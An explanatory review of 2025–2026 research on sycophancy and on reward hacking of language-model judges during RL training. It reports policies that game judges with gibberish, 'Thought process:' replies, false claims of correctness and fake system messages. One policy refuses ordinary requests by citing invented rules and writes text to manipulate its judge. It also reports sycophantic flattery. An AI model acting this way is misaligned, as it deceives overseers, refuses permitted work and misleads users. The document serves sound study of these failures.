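In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (November 2026) question how much of the blame belongs to preferences. They tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The first copy had only learned to predict text, the second had also learned to imitate example replies, and the third had also been trained on human or AI preferences. Two of the models then had a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

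The study used three tests of sycophancy, all scored as percentages, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The second measures how often it sides with the user's opinions, and a neutral model would score 50%. The third covers personal advice, including how often the model validates people whom others had judged to be in the wrong.

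| Test and model | Text prediction only | After imitation | After preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objections, SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Objections, OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Objections, Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
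| Advice, SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice, OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice, Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it in another four. The largest increase after imitation training came from OLMo 3's final stage, which added 11.7 points on opinions.

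Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Imitation and preference-training examples had similar average scores, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many imitation examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for every model were all imitation data, and datasets about personas tended to score high. This association does not establish that those datasets made the models sycophantic.

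Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy mainly to preference data, while Yang and colleagues found that imitation had produced most of it before preference training. Their results on preference training are still compatible. Shapira and colleagues' theory predicts that sycophancy increases only where the reward favours agreement, which allows for mixed results like these. It also predicts little change where a model already agrees almost every time, as SmolLM3 did on opinions. In all three models, the preferred replies in the preference data activated the sycophancy direction more than the rejected ones, which also fits the theory.

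The study provides limited evidence about judges for two reasons. All three models learned from preferences by methods that adjust the policy directly from pairs of replies, without a separate reward model or judge scoring new replies. Stronger models had also written many of the examples for imitation, so some of the sycophancy that the small models imitated may have come from the stronger models' own preference training.

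In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) audited human preference data and found only a modest lean towards agreement. They compared how strongly preferred and rejected replies validated the user. In data from Anthropic's crowdworkers, the preferred reply was the more validating one in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and 1.5 points in a dataset from annotators in five countries.

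Much of this bias was harmless because the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in the Chatbot Arena votes and −2.3 points in the five-country data. The size and even the direction of the bias therefore depend on who the labellers are and what the developer asks them to do.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released chatbot involved feedback from users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided that this was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

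OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of why the update made the model sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

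A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a correcting reply scores 0.3 higher than an agreeing one on the main signal but 0.5 lower on user ratings. With weights of 0.8 for the main signal and 0.2 for user ratings, the correcting reply leads by 0.14. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the agreeing reply leads by 0.02. GRPO would then magnify this small lead if the replies did not differ in other ways. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.

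Thumbs-up ratings, unlike a judge's scores, come from the person the reply flatters. A judge scores a conversation it took no part in, and its prompt can include instructions to penalise flattery. OpenAI also did not explain what its main reward signal consisted of. The episode is therefore good evidence that rewarding user approval is risky, but it does not show how a judge would have scored the same replies.

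OpenAI's pre-release checks missed the problem. The automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway, later called this the wrong decision, and promised to add tests for sycophancy.

The company also noted that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models with invented user profiles. Without any further training, placing a matching profile directly before the user's message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

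### Whether judges favour agreeable mistakes

The clearest direct evidence concerns reward models rather than judges. Fein and colleagues took factual and reasoning questions for which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, added a user's suggestion to each question, and checked the scores again.

| Reward model | Favours the user's wrong answer | Favours the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
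| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Because the test included only questions that each model had got right, the user's suggestion must have changed the scores. Even the best of the five models favored the wrong answer in nearly a quarter of cases where the user suggested it. Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias by deleting the direction in the model's activations that corresponded to agreeing with the user. Whenever this reduced agreement with wrong answers, it also caused other harm, such as reducing agreement with right ones. The same method had worked for biases involving length and expressions of doubt.

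Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested judges as the source of reward. From 3,602 values that appear in real AI conversations, they selected 20 because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote two rubrics for each value, one emphasising it and one emphasising its opposite. Its instructions did not mention sycophancy, but some rubrics came close to requiring it. The supportiveness rubric penalised replies that challenged the user's position, and the social harmony rubric rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

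The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO for 1,000 steps on each rubric. They then tested the policies on about 3,300 messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement. A separate grader scored the replies, with access to information on whether each user's claim was valid.

| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasises the value | 39.9% |
| Neutral | 37.9% |
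| Emphasises the opposite | 36.9% |

The average gap between the paired rubrics was small, at 2.95 points, but the gap was in the same direction for all 20 values. It was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The gap also grew during training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500, and there is no sign that it had stopped growing by step 1,000. With 20 randomly chosen values, some gaps were positive and others negative.

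This is good evidence that a well-meant rubric can make a policy more sycophantic, but weak evidence of how large the problem is in practice, because the experiment used one small policy and values chosen to produce the effect. It also does not show that judges are naturally biased towards agreement. If a judge follows a rubric against contentious corrections, the fault lies in the rubric.

Neither experiment tests the case that matters most for a well-designed rubric, in which a judge must score a warm but wrong reply and a brusque but correct one for accuracy. The evidence that ordinary judges would prefer the warm reply is therefore indirect. It comes from reward models, from judges' bias towards other kinds of appealing style, and from the fact that accuracy is harder to check than sympathy is to recognise.

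Some evidence also suggests that judges can recognise sycophancy when they have the right instructions and information. The grader in the rubric experiment matched people's labels on about 92% of 398 examples. It first had to establish whether the user's claim was valid, which an empathy rubric alone would not require.

### Scoring firmness and validation separately

A judge that checks only for sycophancy can make a policy overcorrect. If a chatbot answered the grieving woman with only "Microwave ovens don't cause cancer", the reply would pass a test of factual firmness, but few people would call it good. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, therefore give each conversation two scores. The sycophancy score covers whether the model judges claims on the evidence, resists pressure, changes its mind for good reasons, and keeps praise and advice in proportion. The second score,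 for what they call calibrated validation, covers whether the model acknowledges what the user has shared, represents it accurately and respects the user's right to decide.

The benchmark has 500 scenarios, 390 for sycophancy and 110 for validation. A language model plays the user and applies pressure over five messages, adapting to the chatbot's replies. Another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, scores the whole conversation from 1 (pass) to 4 (severe failure). To assess validation, the judge must disregard the reply's warm words and evaluate whether the rest still addresses this particular person. This should stop a chatbot from passing with a stock phrase of sympathy. On a held-out set, the judge's agreement with human labels (weighted kappa) was 0.63 for sycophancy and 0.66 for validation.

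With ordinary instructions, eight current models failed between 26% and 64% of the sycophancy scenarios. Seven of them failed at most 5.5% of the validation scenarios, but Grok 4.6, which had the lowest sycophancy rate, failed 26%. These rates don't describe typical conversations, because Pulipaka and colleagues selected for difficult ones. They wrote two versions of each scenario and, when only one made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fail, kept that one.

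The most common failure was giving in to pressure without new evidence. Because 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the chatbot's first reply, a judge that scores only first replies would miss nearly all of them. No model failed by refusing to change its position when the user offered good evidence.

The researchers then instructed the models to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell sharply in all eight, but validation failures rose in all eight. A third set of instructions kept the rules about resisting pressure and asked for warmth in proportion to what the user had shared. Results for two of the models show the trade-off:

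| Model and instructions | Sycophancy failures | Validation failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6-Astra, accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | at most 0.9% |

The combined instructions cut sycophancy by about half or more on all four models that received them, without increasing validation failures. A model can therefore be both warm and firm to a large extent, although accuracy-first instructions still produced the least sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the combined instructions with their own scoring rules in mind, so the improvement may be smaller on other tests.

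FIGS changed only the models' instructions and did not train any models. Pulipaka and colleagues advise against using their judge's two scores as a reward, although the scores would be an obvious choice. They expect that a policy trained on them would learn to satisfy the ten rules as this judge applies them, and that the scores would then no longer reflect how well the policy treats people.

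## Judge errors and rubric gaps under training

A policy's score can rise without its replies getting better, either because the judge gives credit that the rubric does not allow or because the rubric leaves out something important. A better judge helps only with the first problem. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI published an experiment that measures the two problems separately.

### A weak judge, a strong judge and a reference panel

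Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, and the reward was a weighted sum of yes/no verdicts. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, with all other settings the same. The strong judge costs much more to run, which is one reason developers still use weak ones.

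A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same replies with the same rubrics and instructions, but did not influence training. If the training judge's score rises faster than the panel's, the difference can only come from how the judges applied the rubrics.

On the untrained policy's replies, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both fields. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and when it disagreed, it was usually too generous. In science, 19.8% of its verdicts wrongly gave credit and 4.4% wrongly withheld it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in judges and automatic checks, describes such leniency as typical.

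The panel also consists of language models, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared its verdicts with about 3,200 from human experts in each field. The panel members had macro F1 scores between 79 and 81. The weak judge scored only a few points lower, with 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The strong judge scored 80 in both fields, about the same as the panel members, so the panel is not clearly better than the strong judge at single verdicts. Some of the strong judge's credits that the panel rejected may therefore have been correct.

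### How much of the new credit is undeserved

Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the policy on 300 new prompts and looked at the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the credit is new, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects the credit; otherwise N and J are 0. If the new credits are worth 20 points and the whole panel rejects credits worth 8 of those points, the rate is 40%. Requiring a unanimous rejection makes the estimate conservative, and counting only new credits shows what the policy has just learned.

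| Field and training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 83% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak | 76% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The judge's ordinary errors can explain why 39% of credits in medicine were undeserved at the start of training. The untrained policy met about a quarter of the medical rubrics by weight. At that level, the weak judge would credit about 28 of every 100 criteria, and about 10 of those 28 credits (36%) would be undeserved. The later rise to 65% needs another explanation.

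Some of the rise could reflect a shortage of genuine improvements late in training, since the rate is a share of new credit. But the policy also stopped improving while its reward kept growing. When the medical policy was trained with the weak judge, the panel's score for it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 350 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score rose almost to the end.

Results were similar on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

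Using a more capable policy did not prevent exploitation. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies, the panel scored them higher than the 7-billion-parameter policy, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

For questions with known answers, researchers can calculate exactly how far a judge's pass rate exceeds the policy's true accuracy. Let a be the share of answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers that it rejects. Then:

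pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model trained to get its answers past a judge without a reference answer became much better at getting wrong answers accepted but hardly any better at finding right ones. The judge's acceptance rate rose while the model's accuracy stayed almost unchanged at about 20%. The gap between the two reached 72 percentage points, out of a possible 80.

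### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 undeserved credits from their four main runs. For each, GPT-5.4 compared the training judge's explanation with the panel's and wrote a sentence explaining the judge's error. The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The examples below are invented and concern a user who asks about new sleeping tablets.

| Error | Share of cases | What the criterion requires | What the judge accepts |
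|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | A warning against alcohol and against driving the next morning | A warning against alcohol |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | A statement that the tablets can be habit-forming | Advice to take them for no more than two weeks |
| Accepting something related to the required claim | 29.4% | Advice to take the tablet right before getting into bed | A paragraph about keeping regular bedtimes |

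The most common fault, at 33% of all cases, was missing one of two required points. In about half of the second group, the main claim was present but a required reason, contrast or qualification was missing.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect a basic difficulty in applying rubrics rather than weaknesses specific to one model. However, they told GPT-5.4 to describe each error without mentioning its subject matter. If a policy had learned a trick that worked only for questions about drug doses, for example, the descriptions would not have shown it.

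All three errors could easily occur in ordinary conversation. If a criterion requires a reply to both comfort a grieving user and correct her false belief, a judge could accept a reply that only comforts her. The study did not include such criteria, though, and its evidence comes only from medicine and science.

### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Measuring the exploitation rate requires three expensive models to grade every reply. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, a signal that needs no judge. It measures how closely the policy's normal replies resemble those it would write if it could see the rubric.

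The policy first writes ten replies to each of 300 prompts with the rubric included in its instructions. The program then calculates how probable these replies are for the same policy, once with the rubric in view and once without it:

gap = average of (ℓ without rubric − ℓ with rubric)

Here ℓ is a reply's average log-probability per token. If ℓ is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.7 with it, the gap is −0.2, so each token is on average about 18% less probable without the rubric. As the policy learns to follow the rubric without having it in the prompt, the gap moves towards zero.

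Replies written with the rubric in view are a good standard for comparison. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained policy 0.75 when the policy could see the rubric and 0.25 when it could not. The replies written with the rubric also stayed good throughout training, so a drop in the standard does not explain why the gap closed.

In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judges, it came closest to zero in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. A developer could therefore use it to decide when to stop, although the timing made little difference in these runs. For the three sizes of medical policy, stopping when the gap was closest to zero would have lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45–1.81% for stopping when the weak judge's score was highest.

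The signal measures only how far the policy has learned the rubric, so it cannot detect what the rubric leaves out. The signal kept improving until the end of training with the strong judge in medicine, even though the panel preferred the untrained model's replies when grading without the rubric.

### What the rubrics left out

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for rubric gaps by comparing how the untrained model and the policy trained with the strong medical judge replied to 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy's replies on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's replies on 78.4% when it did not.

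In the comparison without rubrics, the panel also rated the replies from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

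The panel probably preferred the untrained model in these ratings partly because its instructions were to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate reply. Many patients would agree with that rule, but it penalizes the kind of reply the trained policy had learned to write.

Judge errors also contributed to the decline. In medicine, GPT-5.4's overall rating fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and by 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. The stronger judge reduced the decline by more than half in medicine and by about four-fifths in science.

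The remaining decline may be due to what the rubrics reward. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded correctness or avoiding something unwanted. Rubric writers can easily list facts that a good reply should contain, but not every way in which a reply might be misleading or bloated.

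During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. The largest increase, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical reply. The share of correctness and avoidance criteria that the policy met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

Replies that met more inclusion criteria also made more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false was practically uncorrelated with the number of criteria met. This suggests that the policy made more false claims because it made more claims overall, and that it did not become less accurate per claim.

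These are only correlations, as Mahmoud and colleagues point out, so they do not establish that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline. They had enough computing power for only one training run per setting, so they do not know how much the results vary between runs. They also checked the panel against human experts on single criteria, but not on preferences between whole replies.

The same policy's overall rating fell less on HealthBench questions, by 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues consider the smaller decline consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which put 22.5% of the weight on correctness and avoidance. But the policy had not trained on those rubrics, and the panel did not use them for these ratings, so the difference must come from something else, such as the questions themselves.

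### Testing the explanation

Ryu, Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Eat Your Precision* (October 2026) with the same policy model and rubric collection but a newer training judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When GPT-5.4 compared replies without rubrics, it preferred the trained policy to the untrained model on only 3.1% of medical prompts and 38.6% of science prompts. The trained policy's medical replies were nearly four times as long as before, and the share of sentences that were necessary and correct fell from 47% to 26%. This confirms the decline with a different training judge, although GPT-5.4 followed the same instructions as in the Scale AI study, including the rule about long lists.

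Ryu and colleagues also tried two changes that would help if the imbalance in the rubrics were the whole problem. The medical win rate rose only to 8.5% when they gave more weight to the criteria on correctness and avoidance, and to 4.3% when they instead added two general criteria, that every part of the reply is needed and that every claim is correct. Neither change made the replies much shorter.

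A general yes/no criterion may give the policy too little to learn from. If all 16 replies to a prompt contain at least one unnecessary sentence, they all fail, and the policy gets no reward for cutting ten unnecessary sentences down to two. Ryu and colleagues had much more success with a reward that checks each sentence, which supports the view that the original reward gave the policy too little reason to leave things out.

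*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum, since grouping the same medical criteria reduced the damage. The two explanations are compatible, because a rubric with no penalty for padding does more harm when each extra item earns its own points.

One policy from that study answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care must not be buried in text. The training prompts did not cause the drop in scores, since the model's score on the doctors' criteria rose from 54.1 to 66.3 when the researchers trained it to imitate example replies from the same dataset.

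The study also trained separate policies for science, dialogue and writing, then had two judges compare replies without a rubric:

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The decline in medicine doesn't carry over directly to dialogue. There, both judges preferred the trained policy, though GPT-5.6-luna only narrowly, but the study's own measure of the replies' appropriateness fell by 7 points. In science, the result depended almost entirely on the judge, so a developer who used only one could have reached either conclusion.

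### Judges that reason before they score

A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a score might be harder to exploit. In March 2026, researchers at Yale and Meta tested this on general chat prompts. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treated GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge from the Scale AI study, as the standard of quality. (They are a different group from Liu and colleagues, who trained one policy with five judges.)

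GPT-OSS-120B scored about 164,000 replies from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict its scores. Some learned to give the score directly. Others first learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning, then were trained by reinforcement learning to match its scores more closely. The researchers used these Qwen3 judges to train three small policies on about 117,000 other prompts. GPT-OSS-120B then scored the policies' replies to 1,000 new prompts.

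| Training judge | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B | Policy's final score from GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, direct score, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned without examples from GPT-OSS-120B | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned from GPT-OSS-120B | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning learned from GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3 | High |

Agreement, measured here by Krippendorff's alpha (100 is perfect and 0 is chance), was almost no help in predicting what would happen in training. The rubric-aided judge had the highest agreement in the table, yet the policies trained with it still ended up reward hacking. They earned nearly the highest possible score from that judge while their score from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Using larger judges delayed the reward hacking but did not prevent it.

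Judges that wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning before scoring also produced policies with higher scores from GPT-OSS-120B than judges that wrote 43 or 200. The judge also had to learn from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, since an ordinary Qwen3-4B used as a reasoning judge brought little improvement.

The scores of the policies trained with reasoning judges improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, which suggested that the policies had found a shortcut. The researchers read 100 replies from one policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B with the 4B reasoning judge, and found that it was deceiving GPT-OSS-120B, the model judging its replies. In all 100, the policy refused an ordinary request by citing an invented rule and added text to persuade GPT-OSS-120B that refusing was correct. GPT-OSS-120B's instructions already warned against replies written to manipulate the score, and more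 specific warnings did not help.

The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark by comparing each reply with one from a baseline model. This policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. A policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. Its replies misrepresented what the user had asked for, and GPT-4.1 tended to accept the false description. A developer relying only on the benchmark could have concluded that an 8-billion-parameter model was nearly as good as o3.

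The trick probably worked on GPT-OSS-120B because of how the reasoning judges learned, though Liu and colleagues do not establish why it worked. A judge that imitates a stronger model's reasoning may also acquire its weaknesses. If so, some of the replies that training finds to exploit the smaller judge will also work on the stronger one. *Checking the Checkers* says the reasoning judges "moved the hacking to the gold judge", meaning the judge that served as the standard. The judges that gave only scores apparently had different weaknesses, so the tricks that fooled them did not fool GPT-OSS-120B.

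High scores from a strong judge may therefore reflect good replies or successful deception. The Scale AI study reduces this risk by using a panel from three developers that had no part in training its judges. OpenAI made both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, and Liu and colleagues did not report whether the deception also worked on judges from other developers. A human reader would have noticed the deception at once, because the user had asked for an essay and received a refusal.

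## Which flaw in a judge a policy finds, and when

A policy can exploit a flaw in a judge only if it sometimes writes the kind of text that triggers the flaw. Suppose a judge gives full marks to any reply that ends with a line of Latin. If the policy never writes Latin, training has no such replies to reinforce. To predict which flaw a policy will exploit, a developer therefore has to examine the policy as well as the judge.

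A policy does not always exploit a flaw that tests of the judge alone reveal. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on maths problems, using small judges that compared its answers with the known ones. (They are not the Huang and colleagues behind Rubicon or CARE.) One judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, accepted 21% of answers made of gibberish and 24% of those made only of symbols such as "{", yet the policy did not exploit it. The researchers then fine-tuned this judge, which made it more accurate on ordinary answers. After about 450 training iterations with the fine-tuned judge, the policy began to answer with a single "{" or long strings of gibberish. Its reward jumped, while its true accuracy eventually collapsed.

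Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a similar accident. Their policy's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked them correct. The researchers then submitted "Thought process:" as the answer to factual and common-sense questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted it 67% of the time, GPT-4o 29% and Claude 4 0.5%.

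### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine two rates that a developer can measure before training. The policy's propensity for a pattern, p, is the share of its replies that consist of that pattern. The judge's false-positive rate, f, is the share of such replies that it wrongly accepts. If the policy writes N replies per training step, then:

exposure = N × p × f

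Exposure is the number of undeserved rewards that the pattern can expect to earn per step when training begins. In the following invented example, a policy writes 256 replies per step, and some of its wrong answers come with text that can fool the judge:

| Pattern | Share of replies | Judge accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority ("As a specialist, I can confirm this") | 3% | 10% | 0.8 |
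| Claim of correctness ("This answer is correct") | 1.5% | 60% | 2.3 |
| Fake system message telling the judge to pass the reply | 0.3% | 90% | 0.7 |

The policy will probably exploit the claim of correctness first, because that earns more rewards than claims of authority or the fake system message. This is true even though the policy writes claims of authority twice as often and the fake message fools the judge more reliably. A developer who tested only the judge would have worried most about the fake message.

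### The test with seven judges

Lyu and colleagues tested this kind of prediction using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the policy and maths problems with whole-number answers. The judge saw the correct answer and supplied the only reward, while the researchers used a hidden, fixed check to identify which replies were correct.

The researchers studied 14 patterns, 13 from Huang, Zeng and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. On its own, the policy wrote them in only 19 of about 175,000 replies. The researchers therefore seeded the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers rotated these shares across three starting policies, so a pattern's share did not depend on how easily it fooled the judges.

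Before reinforcement learning began, the researchers measured each pattern's false-positive rate on 471 problems and how often it appeared in 4,000 replies. They then trained the policy for 300 steps with GRPO. They counted a pattern as exploited once wrong but accepted replies with that pattern were at least 5 percentage points more common than at the start in two successive tests.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. Choosing the pattern with the highest false-positive rate would have correctly predicted only six of these cases, and choosing the one with the highest propensity only two. In five runs, the first pattern exploited had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity, as in the invented example.

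Another measure is how often a score ranks a pattern that the policy exploited above one that it did not. Guessing would give 50%. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranked 97% of such pairs correctly, the false-positive rate alone 94% and propensity alone 85%. The false-positive rate does well because it rules out the many patterns that a judge hardly ever accepts. The judge's overall accuracy ranked only 38% of pairs correctly, so the policy exploited the more accurate judges slightly more often.

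The two judges from the earlier puzzle show how that can happen. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original on ordinary answers, but it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. The policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original judge in one.

The 12 correct predictions are weaker evidence than 12 independent ones would be, because those runs began from only three fine-tuned policies. Lyu and colleagues trained six more policies from separate starting points, each with only two patterns. They chose each pair so that one of the two factors alone would predict the wrong pattern. Exposure predicted the right one in all six runs. In one run, the policy claimed authority in 2.1% of its replies, and the judge accepted 61% of those claims. The policy offered an empty proof in 0.6% of its replies, and the judge accepted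 90% of those proofs. The policy exploited the claim of authority first, at step 60.

Together, the two patterns made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples in these runs, closer to what could happen by accident. Khalifa and Khan (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found that when as little as 1% of fine-tuning examples contain reward hacking, the behaviour can return during later reinforcement learning.

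In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one pattern, as a developer might after discovering it. In three of these runs, exposure correctly predicted which remaining pattern the policy would exploit first. The false-positive rate did not predict it in any of them. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited before, the policy exploited another one only 10 or 20 steps later.

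### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even patterns with an exposure of 9.4 did not spread. Lyu and colleagues ran 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge only on the hard set, and in no pair did it do so only on the easy set.

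The way GRPO computes advantages explains much of this. When the judge accepts a share q of the eight replies in a group, the standard formula gives each accepted reply an advantage of:

√[ 7(1 − q) / (8q) ]

A reply gets an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but only 0.54 if it is one of six accepted. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of all replies on hard problems and nearly two-thirds on easy ones, so an undeserved reward counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems.

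Training also discourages a pattern each time the judge rejects it. Averaged over acceptances and rejections, the advantage of a pattern is roughly:

√(7/8) × (f − q) / √[ q(1 − q) ]

A pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time gets an average advantage of +0.94 on hard problems, where q is 0.20, but −0.08 on easy ones, where q is 0.64. On easy problems an honest attempt succeeds more often than the pattern does, so training suppresses the pattern. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the false-positive rate in the exposure score with this average advantage, the share of correctly ranked pairs rose from 97% to 99%. But the hard and easy problems came from different sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole gap between them.

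Easy tasks offer no such protection if a reply can do the task and exploit the flaw at the same time. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes short training runs in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote texts that had to follow rules a program could check. The reward secretly included a bonus for the word "silver".

| Difficulty of the visible task | Steps until the hidden bonus reached half its maximum |
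|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 38 |
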